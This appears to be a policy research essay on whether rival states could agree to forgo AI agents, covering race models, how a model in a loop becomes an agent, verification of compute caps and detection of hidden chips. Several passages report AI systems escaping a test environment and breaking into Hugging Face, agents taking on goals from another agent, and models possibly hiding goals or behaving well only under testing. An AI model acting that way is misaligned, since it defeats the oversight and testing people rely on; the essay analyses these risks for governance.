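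In the model, a catastrophe can be at most as bad as winning is good. This assumption favours racing, since most people would consider the harm of extinction much greater than the benefit of winning.

Inspections could cause a problem for an agreement that depends on them, because they may reveal how close the rival is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to get ahead when they discover they are nearly level. On balance, it finds public information safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. A race to superintelligence might well be that decisive.

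Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when states would deploy a risky technology before learning how to reduce its risks. They find that the lagging state holds off until it catches up with the leader, as long as the two are only moderately hostile or the lagging state isn't very capable. This is somewhat reassuring about weak holdouts, but less so about China, which is highly capable and which many American officials consider highly hostile.

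Roussel and colleagues allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of any victory. Each state in their model either races or pauses. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. Pausing removes that risk.

Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and extra speed is likely to decide the race. Under the paper's formulas, both states race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if the other does and to race if the other races. If extra speed is less likely to decide the race, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so restraint is possible even when catastrophe would be less bad.

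The model also has a case that resembles the lone builder. Suppose one state is so far ahead that it would win 95% of the time if both took the same precautions. It can rationally pause even if the other races, but its restraint doesn't prevent the race. Cutting corners is the laggard's only real chance of winning, so it still races unless catastrophe is about 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion".

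Their pause is also easier to accept than giving up agents for good. When both states pause in the model, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, safely, and collects the prize. A permanent ban would take that prize away, so the thresholds for it could be quite different. (One member of the team is Aguirre, who campaigns for a ban.)

### An argument from the racers' own assumptions

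Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume, as people who favour a race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that on these assumptions racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to be left helpless might attack first, as proponents of MAIM also predict. Losing control of an AI that can defeat every army would be disastrous. And even if its owners keep control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy.

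All three dangers lower the value of building alone, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in an assurance game. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, building alone 2, mutual building 1 and refraining alone 0. By the formula above, a state would need to be only 1/9, or about 11%, confident that the other will refrain. They argue that verification could therefore be "far from perfect and still enable cooperation".

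Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. The United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will, and it considers Chinese dominance exactly as bad as extinction. It therefore builds, since 10% is less than 20%. It would refrain only if it were more than 90% confident that China would refrain too.

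The two examples differ because, in the first, a state's payoff from refraining alone is only 1 lower than its payoff when both build. Katzke and Futerman say the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual building widens. That is true if mutual restraint gets better, or if mutual building gets worse while refraining alone stays the same. But a decisive military advantage also makes refraining alone much worse. If refraining alone is as bad as catastrophe in the illustrative game (L = −10), a state needs 88% confidence even at the higher risks.

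The Manhattan Trap is convincing that a race isn't necessarily a prisoner's dilemma. It is less convincing that weak verification would be enough, because the assumption that makes racing so dangerous also makes it risky to trust a rival.

### When many actors can build

With more than two actors, the unilateralist's curse means that restraint can fail even if nobody wants to cheat. Suppose twenty laboratories all want what is best for humanity, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous agent is safe. There is then a 64% chance that at least one builds such an agent.

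With five laboratories the chance would be 23%, and with a hundred it would be over 99%. To get it below 10% with twenty laboratories, each would need an error rate of about half a percent.

A laboratory that knows about the curse should ask why nobody else has gone ahead. If nineteen competent teams have considered the same agent and decided not to build it, they may have noticed something it missed. A voting rule would help far more. If eleven of the twenty teams had to approve the agent, the chance of a mistaken approval would be less than one in a billion.

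Both calculations assume that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. But real laboratories read the same papers and hire from the same universities. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance that somebody builds would be only 5%, but a vote wouldn't help, because they would all be wrong at once. Real laboratories presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

In the assurance game, a state also needs more trust in each of the others when there are more of them. If it needs 45% confidence that none of nineteen others will build agents, and they decide independently, each has to be about 96% likely to refrain. If it needs 79% confidence, each has to be almost 99% likely to refrain. This only roughly extends a two-state game, since the payoffs would change too, but it suggests why reducing the number of actors able to build agents would help.

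### What the models leave out

Most of these models have the players choose once. In reality a state can watch its rival for years and respond to what it sees. This usually makes cooperation easier, since a state that cheats can lead its partner to stop holding back. Repeated interaction helps less if one successful violation ends the game. Roussel and colleagues also mention that a state that lost the race might go on to build its own superintelligence, adding to the danger.

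States also don't make decisions as single actors. Presidents face elections, and companies have their own payoffs. A catastrophe would harm humanity far more than any company, because a company can lose only what it has. According to Franzen, Anthropic warns in its own filing that losses from a severe enough AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. Building agents may therefore be worthwhile for a company even when it isn't for its country.

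The most serious omission is disagreement about the risk. The illustrative game assumes that both states believe the same numbers. Suppose instead that one state believes the higher risks, 20% and 30%, while the other believes they are 1% and 2%. With L = 0, the second state expects a payoff of 2.87 from building alone and 1.27 even if both build, so it prefers a race to an agreement. Inspections can't help, because it doesn't want to refrain.

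The worried state expects the other to build, so it does slightly better by building too, and it ends up in a race that it believes has a 30% chance of killing everyone. One optimistic government is enough to cause this, much as one optimistic laboratory is enough in the unilateralist's curse.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states act on perceived risk, which they argue is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. This shows that officials take the subject more seriously than before. But a government gives up very little by signing a declaration or founding an institute, and it can do both while racing. President Trump's dismissal of the warnings as "hoaxes" in September is more direct evidence of what one of the two decisive governments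 believed, or at least wanted others to think it believed.

Better evidence about the danger could change the governments' incentives more than better inspections would. If it convinced both governments that a lone builder runs a 20% risk of catastrophe, then on the illustrative payoffs neither would want to build if it trusted the other to refrain. Both would build if they were convinced the risk was 1%.

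## Whether inspectors could tell an agent from a non-agent

A state that would forgo AI agents if it trusted its rival to do the same still needs a way to check whether the rival has. To check a limit on training compute, inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computing those chips could have done. A ban on agents is harder to check, because the same model on the same chips can be used either to answer questions or as part of an agent.

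### How a model that answers questions becomes an agent

Suppose a shop's website has gone down, and the owner has a model that only answers questions.

1. The owner describes the goal and the situation, and asks the model for the best next step.
2. The model suggests looking at the server's error log.
3. The owner opens the log and adds its contents to the description.
4. The owner asks for the next step, and goes on like this until the site works.

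So far the owner has carried out every action, but a short program can do this instead. It sends the description to the model, runs whatever command comes back, adds the result to the description and sends it again. The owner no longer needs to be present. The model and the program together are now an AI agent. The model itself hasn't changed, and the goal and the record of progress are in a text file, so an inspector who examined only the model would find nothing new.

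A model that gives only probabilities, such as Scientist AI, needs a slightly longer program to act as an agent. The program lists some possible actions and uses the model to estimate how likely each one is to get the site working. If the estimates are 20% for restarting the server, 55% for restoring a backup and 35% for replacing a file, the program restores the backup. It does so because it is written to choose the action with the highest probability, not because the model prefers that action.

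Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could even do this by accident. They propose guardrails but stress that technical measures alone won't be enough.

### How good an agent the loop makes

A base model is a language model before its developer has trained it to follow instructions. In October 2025, *APTBench* said that testing base models on complete agent tasks was infeasible because they struggled with complex instructions. A year later, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They put six open-weight base models in a loop and gave them real software bugs to fix. They did not retrain the models, but they started each run with a few steps recorded from a trained model and gave a hint if a model repeated itself or tried to finish before changing anything.

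The models fixed between 4% and 39% of the 500 bugs in a single attempt. The best model fixed 62% at least once in eight attempts, but only 14% in all eight. Running a model in a loop can therefore produce an agent that often succeeds but is unreliable.

Even these figures may overstate how much the loop contributes, because some developers now include records of agents at work in the data used to train base models. Qin and colleagues also tested a model of their own at several stages of training. It fixed 10% of the bugs before it had seen any such records, and 27% after a stage that added them and also taught it to handle longer texts.

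Skill at reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model a good agent either. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that open models trained for long reasoning tended to keep thinking when they should have used their tools. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a similar result for a new Russian-made model. A version trained on reasoning but not on tool use did much worse than a Qwen model on most agent tests, even after both had received the same introductory agent training.

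### What agent training adds, and what it costs

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes how developers increasingly train agents on records that include tool calls, checks and corrected failures, so that a model learns to plan, act, verify and recover. Recovery matters because small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct mistakes has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, its chance is 90%.

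This training can take little data and compute. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 78 examples of coding and research work. It scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, while the best existing model they compared it with scored 45.1%. The examples averaged 42,400 tokens (roughly, word fragments), or about 3.3 million in total. For a model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time, one pass through them would take about 6×10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The MIRI draft treaty would allow further training of an existing model up to 10²³ FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much.

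*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports that small models trained on invented tasks with simulated tools surpassed much larger ones. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) mostly refines what a language model already knows, which may partly explain such results.

Neither experiment shows how much compute it takes to train a frontier agent. Companies probably use far more than these experiments did, because they want agents that work reliably on many kinds of task. Still, someone who already has a capable model seems to need only a small fraction of its original training compute to make it a much better agent.

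### The comparison with nuclear material

A state with a capable model but no agent is somewhat like a state with enriched uranium but no bomb. It has already done an expensive part of the work, perhaps lawfully, and its neighbours worry about how quickly it could do the rest. Nuclear inspectors therefore track the material rather than wait for someone to assemble a bomb. The equivalent for AI would be to track capable models.

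AI differs from nuclear material in several ways, most of which make it harder to control. Making a bomb takes specialists, explosives and often further enrichment, at sites that inspectors or spies may notice, whereas a student could write the program needed for a crude agent in an afternoon. Inspectors can weigh uranium and watch a ship carry it away, but a government that surrenders a model may have kept a copy. Running a model differently is also enough to make it an agent, while a power station can't turn its fuel into a bomb just by changing how it runs the reactor.

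One difference is more encouraging. A crude nuclear bomb can destroy a city, but a crude agent often can't fix a bug.

### What a rule could measure

| What the rule limits | What an inspector would see | What the inspector would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Test results and measurements from inside the model | Goals that the model hides or that a program supplies later |
| Training methods | Training data, code and reward records | Small training runs, and loops around models with no agent training |
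| Permissions and tools | The accounts, files and websites a system can reach | Private copies, and agents that get around their permissions |
| Length of unsupervised operation | Logs of what the system did between human approvals | Fast agents, and people who approve everything |
| Total compute | Chips and how long they ran | Small agents, and whether a permitted model is in a loop |

A limit on goal-directedness would come closest to targeting what people fear, but it would be the hardest to apply. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. They had an open-weight OpenAI model find its way through small mazes, some containing a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the useless key 17% of the time, and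 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. It is hard to tell from the outside whether the model had acquired a goal of collecting keys or was merely confused.

An inspector could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model has no goal when it is only bad at pursuing one. A model with hidden goals might fail a test deliberately. Arghal and colleagues learned more by looking inside a model, where they found a rough map of the maze and traces of planned moves. But they studied a tiny world in which they already knew the best route.

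Defining an agent is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else equal. They note that a classifier that gives one category twice the weight of another has a preference by this test. A cancer-screening program adjusted to avoid missing tumours would therefore count as goal-directed, and no government wants to ban that. Many of the tests that Lassiter and Bent collect measure skill, such as whether a system calls the right tool, and don't show what goal the system is pursuing.

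*Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to define goals and beliefs precisely enough to measure them. Even with a good definition, inspectors would have to decide when to measure. According to the paper, hundreds of AI agents in the July attack on Hugging Face adopted a goal that another AI agent had given them. An inspector who had tested those agents beforehand might have found no such goal.

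Training methods are easier to check, at least for large projects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think inspectors could eventually confirm which data and code went into a model without learning its secrets, though much of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. Their methods are for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and a project as small as the one with 78 examples would be far below that scale. It is also unclear what counts as agent data, since the AliceAI developers made some of theirs by converting ordinary text about multi-step tasks into records of tool use.

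Permissions are the easiest thing for an inspector to check, and limiting them would prevent some accidents. But a customer can change them after the inspector leaves, and an agent might not stay within them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts how OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and then broke into Hugging Face.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, would regulate agents by how autonomously they operate, arguing that limits based on computational scale are insufficient for agents whose abilities come mainly from computing done at inference. One way to measure autonomy is by how long an agent works without supervision, but a limit in hours is a poor guide to danger, because an agent may do a day's human work in minutes. The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle doesn't solve this. It uses the time the task takes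 people, and it counts an agent as able if it succeeds half the time at fairly tidy tasks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that this isn't how long an agent can safely be left alone.

Total compute, the measure in the MIRI draft, is easier to check but doesn't distinguish agents from other AI. A compute limit would ban a very large model that only predicts protein shapes and permit a small one that runs a hacking operation. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule can be perfectly verifiable and still fail to address the danger it was written for.

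### The proposal to bar long-term planning agents

Michael Cohen, Bengio and three colleagues proposed a rule based on agency in *Science* in 2024. They argued that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents) and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them, according to CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024).

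They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period. The definition doesn't specify how long.

Cohen said in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy that a safety test for a very capable agent would have to give it a chance to escape human control. The agent may escape if the chance is real, or recognize the test and behave well until its release if the chance is fake. Cohen therefore wants a ban on such agents until researchers know how to build them safely.

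Some systems are easy to classify. A model that a company has trained by trial and error to maximize profit over ten years meets the definition. A model trained purely to imitate people doesn't, because it writes what a person would probably write, whether or not that serves a goal. Cohen would exempt pure imitators no matter how capable they become, since the plans they write should be little better than a human's. An agent whose goal covers only a short episode would also be outside the definition. Cohen once designed such an agent. It works with a person in a sealed room, and its episode ends before the door opens, so it has no reason to influence anything outside.

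A program that calls an imitator in a loop is harder to classify. It could ask the imitator for a hundred plans, ask which would best achieve some goal over ten years, and carry out that plan. Together, the program and the imitator arguably meet the definition of an agent. Whoever wrote the program built that agent, and controls on resources wouldn't stop them, because the expensive part was the imitator, which is exempt.

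Cohen's point about human-level plans offers some reassurance about imitators, although Cohen concedes that retraining might unlock abilities they have but don't show. It offers none about Scientist AI, which would need superhuman abilities to do everything Bengio and colleagues want from it.

To enforce the ban, Cohen would write the definition into law, list the capabilities that would let an agent escape control, and estimate the compute and training methods needed to produce them. Systems trained with too little compute to be dangerous would be exempt. Cohen gave only a very rough compute threshold, a power of ten with an exponent in the twenties or perhaps the thirties. Cohen also accepts that the ban would prohibit some safe systems.

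In practice, inspectors would mostly measure compute and training methods, and the definition of an agent would determine who gets an exemption. The result is close to a capability cap with exceptions, which is still better than a plain cap for anyone who wants to keep non-agentic AI, provided the exceptions are safe.

### Why inspections of agents would be hard to accept

Governments might refuse inspectors access even if the inspectors knew what to look for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two features of a technology make arms control difficult.

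Outsiders can't easily distinguish the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. How hard this is depends on how similar the two look, how much of their development they share, how people deploy them, and how fast one can be converted into the other. The harder it is to distinguish them, the more inspectors need to see.

The other is that armies and businesses use the technology widely. Inspectors then learn a lot about matters outside the agreement, so governments are less willing to let them in. When a technology has both features, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too much.

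They classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in the dead zone, including drones and cyber weapons. Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so a visit to an atomic plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. This helps explain why states have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections.

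The same reasoning applies to a ban on agents, although the line to be drawn is between agents and other AI rather than between military and civilian uses. A forbidden agent and a permitted model can have the same parameters, run on the same chips and share nearly all their training, and converting one into the other can take only hours. Tens of millions of people use agents at work, and the logs an inspector would need to tell whether a model was acting alone would also contain those people's code, contracts and business plans. An agents-only ban is therefore in the dead zone, or very near it.

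A limit on large training runs is closer to the nuclear case. Only a few companies do them, and an inspector can estimate the amount of computing without reading what customers asked a model. But the same data centres often serve customers too, so training isn't completely separate from customer use.

The theory shows that agreement would be difficult, not that it is impossible. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately leave politics out, and their sample of 24 technologies is small. Drones also don't pose a risk of escaping the control of the army that owns them. A government that feared its own agents as much as its rival's might accept more intrusive inspections than governments have accepted for drones.

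### Whether a ban on agents must become a cap on capability

If anyone with a capable model can make an agent in an afternoon, a ban that covers only agents leaves almost no breakout time. Even weekly inspections could come too late. The obvious remedy is to limit how capable models can be.

The best argument against such a cap starts from a claim by Bengio and colleagues that removing any one of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances would prevent most of the risk of losing control. If they are right, a government could let intelligence grow as long as it limited the other two.

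Inspectors could tell agents from non-agents more easily if the strongest models were kept in a few secure data centres and people could use them only through a monitored service. An agent made by running a model in a loop sends a long series of requests that each include the result of the last. The service could recognize this pattern and refuse to continue after a certain number of steps. Inspectors would then have to check a handful of operators instead of millions of users, and could also check that large training runs included no practice on long tasks. People could still make agents out of published models, but these agents would be weaker.

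This might work fairly well against companies and small groups, as long as nobody stole a model. It would inconvenience some innocent users, because a programmer asking question after question about a difficult bug leaves much the same record of queries as an agent running in a loop.

But crude agents improve as the models inside them do. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, the base model Qwen3-30B fixed between 4% and 7% of the bugs, depending on which program ran the loop. Qwen3.5-35B, a newer and slightly larger model from the same family, fixed between 34% and 39%. Some of the improvement may come from agent records in the newer model's training data. But if much of it comes from general ability, a sufficiently capable model could become a dangerous agent without any agent training.

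Secure data centres also don't restrain the government that controls them. That government can write the loop that turns a model into an agent, and its rivals might not find out until the agent had begun to act.

An agents-only ban could therefore be useful as domestic law, but between rival states it would probably have to include a cap on general capability, set below the point at which a model converted into an agent would be dangerous. Nobody knows where that point is, so negotiators would have to guess, and they would probably define the cap in terms of compute. Today's models could stay in use if they fell under the cap.

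Such a cap would also apply to Scientist AI. Governments could exempt it, but a predictor good enough to replace agents in most scientific work would also be a very good starting point for building an agent.

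## Whether a hidden project would be detected

A cap on compute works only if someone detects violations. Detection gets harder every year because developers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less compute.

### A shrinking target

Suppose a model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the most that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would normally allow. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored site under the agreement, would need about five years to train the model, or about two at the higher speed assumed in the paper. If the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of three each year, after five years it would be 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4×10²¹ FLOP, which the sixteen chips could do in about a week.

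Algorithmic progress may be faster than threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated roughly threefold from the falling price of running open models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found between twofold and sixfold. Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. But *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the rate might be sixtyfold for matching a level that another model has already reached. The fall from five years to one week would take about two and a half years at tenfold a year, and sixteen months at sixtyfold.

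These rates come from a period when researchers worked freely and companies kept buying more chips, so a small hidden project might progress more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more compute in larger training runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI discusses, a newer network design cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in a tiny run and by a factor of 26 in a run thirty times as large. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extrapolates from there to 10²³. Epoch AI also thinks that better training data explains much of the progress, and small projects can get some of those savings. DistilBERT, an early small model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute.

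Under a treaty, the limit therefore erodes much more slowly if governments can also slow research. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today and that this requirement keeps falling tenfold a year. After five years it would be 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in under three weeks. If restrictions on research made each year's progress take ten years instead, the requirement would fall only about threefold in those five years.

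Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can hold a fixed limit indefinitely. They think verification gives people time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

### Downloaded models and scattered training

A builder who only wants to run a capable model doesn't have to train one. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones, and put the gap at four months for the first part of 2026. The gap is larger in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. Hardware is not much of an obstacle either. The same month, NVIDIA (2026) published instructions for running frontier-class models on eight of its small DGX Spark computers.

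Training without a large data centre is harder but has become possible. Chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data, and home internet connections are slow. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years with the simplest method, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. Newer methods send far less data.

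*ImportAI 449* (Clark, March 2026) describes Covenant 72B, a model that about 20 participants trained over the internet, each using eight Nvidia B200 chips. By the usual estimate, training took about 5×10²³ FLOP, half of what the draft treaty would allow. A B200 is worth a little more than two H100s, so each participant had about as much hardware as the draft would permit without monitoring, or slightly more. Clark compares the result to a standard model of 2023 or 2024. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports on behalf of the developer that a later project began training a 100-billion-parameter model on single, scattered chips and reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre.

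Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in scattered training runs is growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but that the largest scattered runs are still about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs (Clark 2026, *Import AI 439*). At those rates they would catch up in five years, though Epoch AI points out that this would take enormous resources. For a treaty, the relevant comparison is with its compute limit rather than the current frontier. By January 2026 the largest scattered runs had already used up to 6×10²³ FLOP, more than half the draft treaty's limit.

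### What inspectors could use now

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the owners of declared chips accurately reported what the chips did, whether that work was allowed, whether the same chips did anything else, and whether anybody has undeclared chips. A cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering, so strong answers to the first three don't make up for a weak answer to the last.

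Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle be enough to answer all four questions. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start on the human checks fairly quickly, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical ones until engineers have made substantial progress.

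In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise found that most of the approaches they surveyed need years of research and development. They are still fairly hopeful, because inspectors with physical access to a data centre can often carry out by hand the checks that the technology can't yet do remotely.

| What inspectors check | Available in 2026 | Needs development |
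|---|---|---|
| New chips | Factory inspections, sales records, cameras | Chips that securely prove where they are |
| Chips already sold | Declarations, physical counts | A reliable way to find small clusters |
| Use of declared chips | Resident inspectors, switching chips off | Secure records inside chips, network taps, precise sensors |
| Undeclared sites | Satellites, power records, spying, whistleblowers | Better detection of small sites |
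| Research | Interviews, auditors, signed statements | Trustworthy automated review of code and of what models are doing |

The draft treaty would also restrict projects smaller than those the six layers are designed for. The smallest of those is roughly 2,000 H100s running for two months, which would perform about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, four times the draft's limit.

### Counting new chips

New chips are the easiest part to control because so few companies can make them. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the specialized memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a declared data centre, and compare the totals at every step.

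In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider this technically sufficient today because, in the worst case, governments could halt production at a handful of factories. A secret factory for frontier chips would currently be too large and complex to build. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which matters because China has its own chip factories.

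Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres, partly because training can be spread across many small sites. Future chips could make tracking easier if their rough location could be verified remotely. Servers in known places would send a chip signals and time its replies. Because the replies can't travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. But the chip would have to store a secret key that its owner couldn't extract, which probably requires better security than existing chips have. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants governments to require this feature in the next generation of chips. He also wants small customers to rent computing instead of buying chips, so that most of the hardware stays in a few places.

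### Chips already sold

Controls on new chips don't cover the millions that companies have already bought. Owners would have to declare those, and inspectors would visit, count them and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed the visits.

The records for checking the declarations are good but incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. This is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and at least ten times the number of chips that Barnett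 says may be needed to train a frontier model.

A very thorough search might do much better, but even if inspectors found 99.9% of the world's chips, about 20,000 would still be missing. If those were all H100s in one place, they could do a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in a day and a half.

Barnett adds that smuggled chips may have left no paper trail, that governments might stockpile chips when they expect a ban, and that armies may not let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Even an honest government can't easily show that a secret military site contains nothing forbidden.

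### What declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where chips are, they must find out what the chips are used for without learning the owner's secrets. In one method, the owner declares every job, inspectors re-run random pieces of a few jobs on computers that both sides trust, and sensors estimate how much work the chips did in total. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of that work, little of it could have gone to a violation.

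The amount of compute left unexplained depends on how precisely inspectors can account for its use. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for their use to within 5%. In thirty days the chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours, of which 360,000 could go unexplained. That is about 5×10²³ FLOP, so in two months the unexplained compute could add up to a banned training run. For this reason, Baker and colleagues think external sensors suit the early years of an agreement, when a violation takes so much compute that small errors don't matter.

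Network taps could narrow the gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short digital fingerprint and a timestamp for all data that enters or leaves a data centre. Inspectors could later require the owner to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints, which would not reveal the data itself. The paper leaves undeclared data centres outside its scope.

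In theory, security features inside the chips would be even more precise, because they could record exactly which model and data a chip used. Early versions exist, and the British AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot of confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues found that these features have a poor record against determined attackers. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Flaws in a chip's design usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

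Scher and Thiergart favour the simpler idea of limiting how fast chips can communicate. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips, but only slow ones to anything outside the group. This would make large training runs very inefficient, because they need fast connections between many chips. Customers' service would be mostly unaffected, since chips can answer text questions over slow connections. Inspectors wouldn't need to see anyone's code. As a last resort, they could have the chips switched off and check that they stay off.

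### Why training is easier to check than inference

The limit on connections works because large training runs are recognizable, with thousands of chips working together on one job for weeks or months. Inference needs far less coordination. Barnett estimates that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few, and separate copies don't have to communicate at all. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on big clusters to control training, but they may have to find nearly every small one to control inference.

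Large-scale inference is also becoming harder to detect. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that newer models use only part of their network for each request, which makes the activity look more like ordinary computing. Many small sites can together provide as much computing as one large site without any of them standing out. Each chip can also run more inference than before. Epoch AI reported in November that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

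A government also can't undo the training of a dangerous model by deleting it. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk. Developers make many copies during training, so even an honest developer couldn't prove it had destroyed them all. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that it would be much easier never to train such a model.

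Inspectors could do more at declared sites. AI companies already run automated filters over users' requests to catch misuse, and they could extend these to forbidden research. It would be harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the filter covers every request and that nobody can fool it. Scher and Thiergart suggest guarding a model so strictly that its parameters never leave one data centre, and then watching that data centre closely. This could work for a new closed model whose developer cooperates from the start, but not for models that people have already downloaded.

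### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals focus mostly on declared chips rather than hidden ones. They expect verification to fail first at detecting hidden chips. Scher also calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. All three want restraint to be enforceable, so their pessimism here deserves some weight.

Satellites can spot large data centres by their cooling equipment. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an automated classifier of satellite images recognized every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s), but missed all four smaller ones. A small site needs only the kind of cooling that many ordinary buildings have, and millions of other businesses use a similar amount of electricity.

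The table combines their assessment with the time each site would need for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, at the speed assumed above.

| Size of site | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Would outsiders notice the building? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 9½ months | Almost certainly not |
| 1,000 H100s | 4 weeks | Probably not |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | Usually, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | Yes, unless the owner hides it well |

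A site of 1,000 chips would therefore be hard to see and could break the limit in a month. At the draft's 2025 price for H100s, the chips would cost about $30 million, which most governments and many companies could afford. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner tried hard to conceal them, though they think hiding the largest would be difficult. They stress that their detection limit comes from one open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

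A higher limit would be much easier to police. Aguirre's proposal bans only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, an amount of computation that would take a site with 10,000 H100s about eight years. But it would permit runs a thousand times larger than the MIRI draft does, and some of those might produce the systems that governments want to prevent. Negotiators would have to choose between a limit they can verify by looking for buildings and a stricter one for which they would depend on chip records and people who know about the project.

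### Monitoring research

Compute checks can miss research that uses little compute. Roughly half of the innovations in Barnett's analysis, for example, needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents. In total compute, that is around 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in four days.

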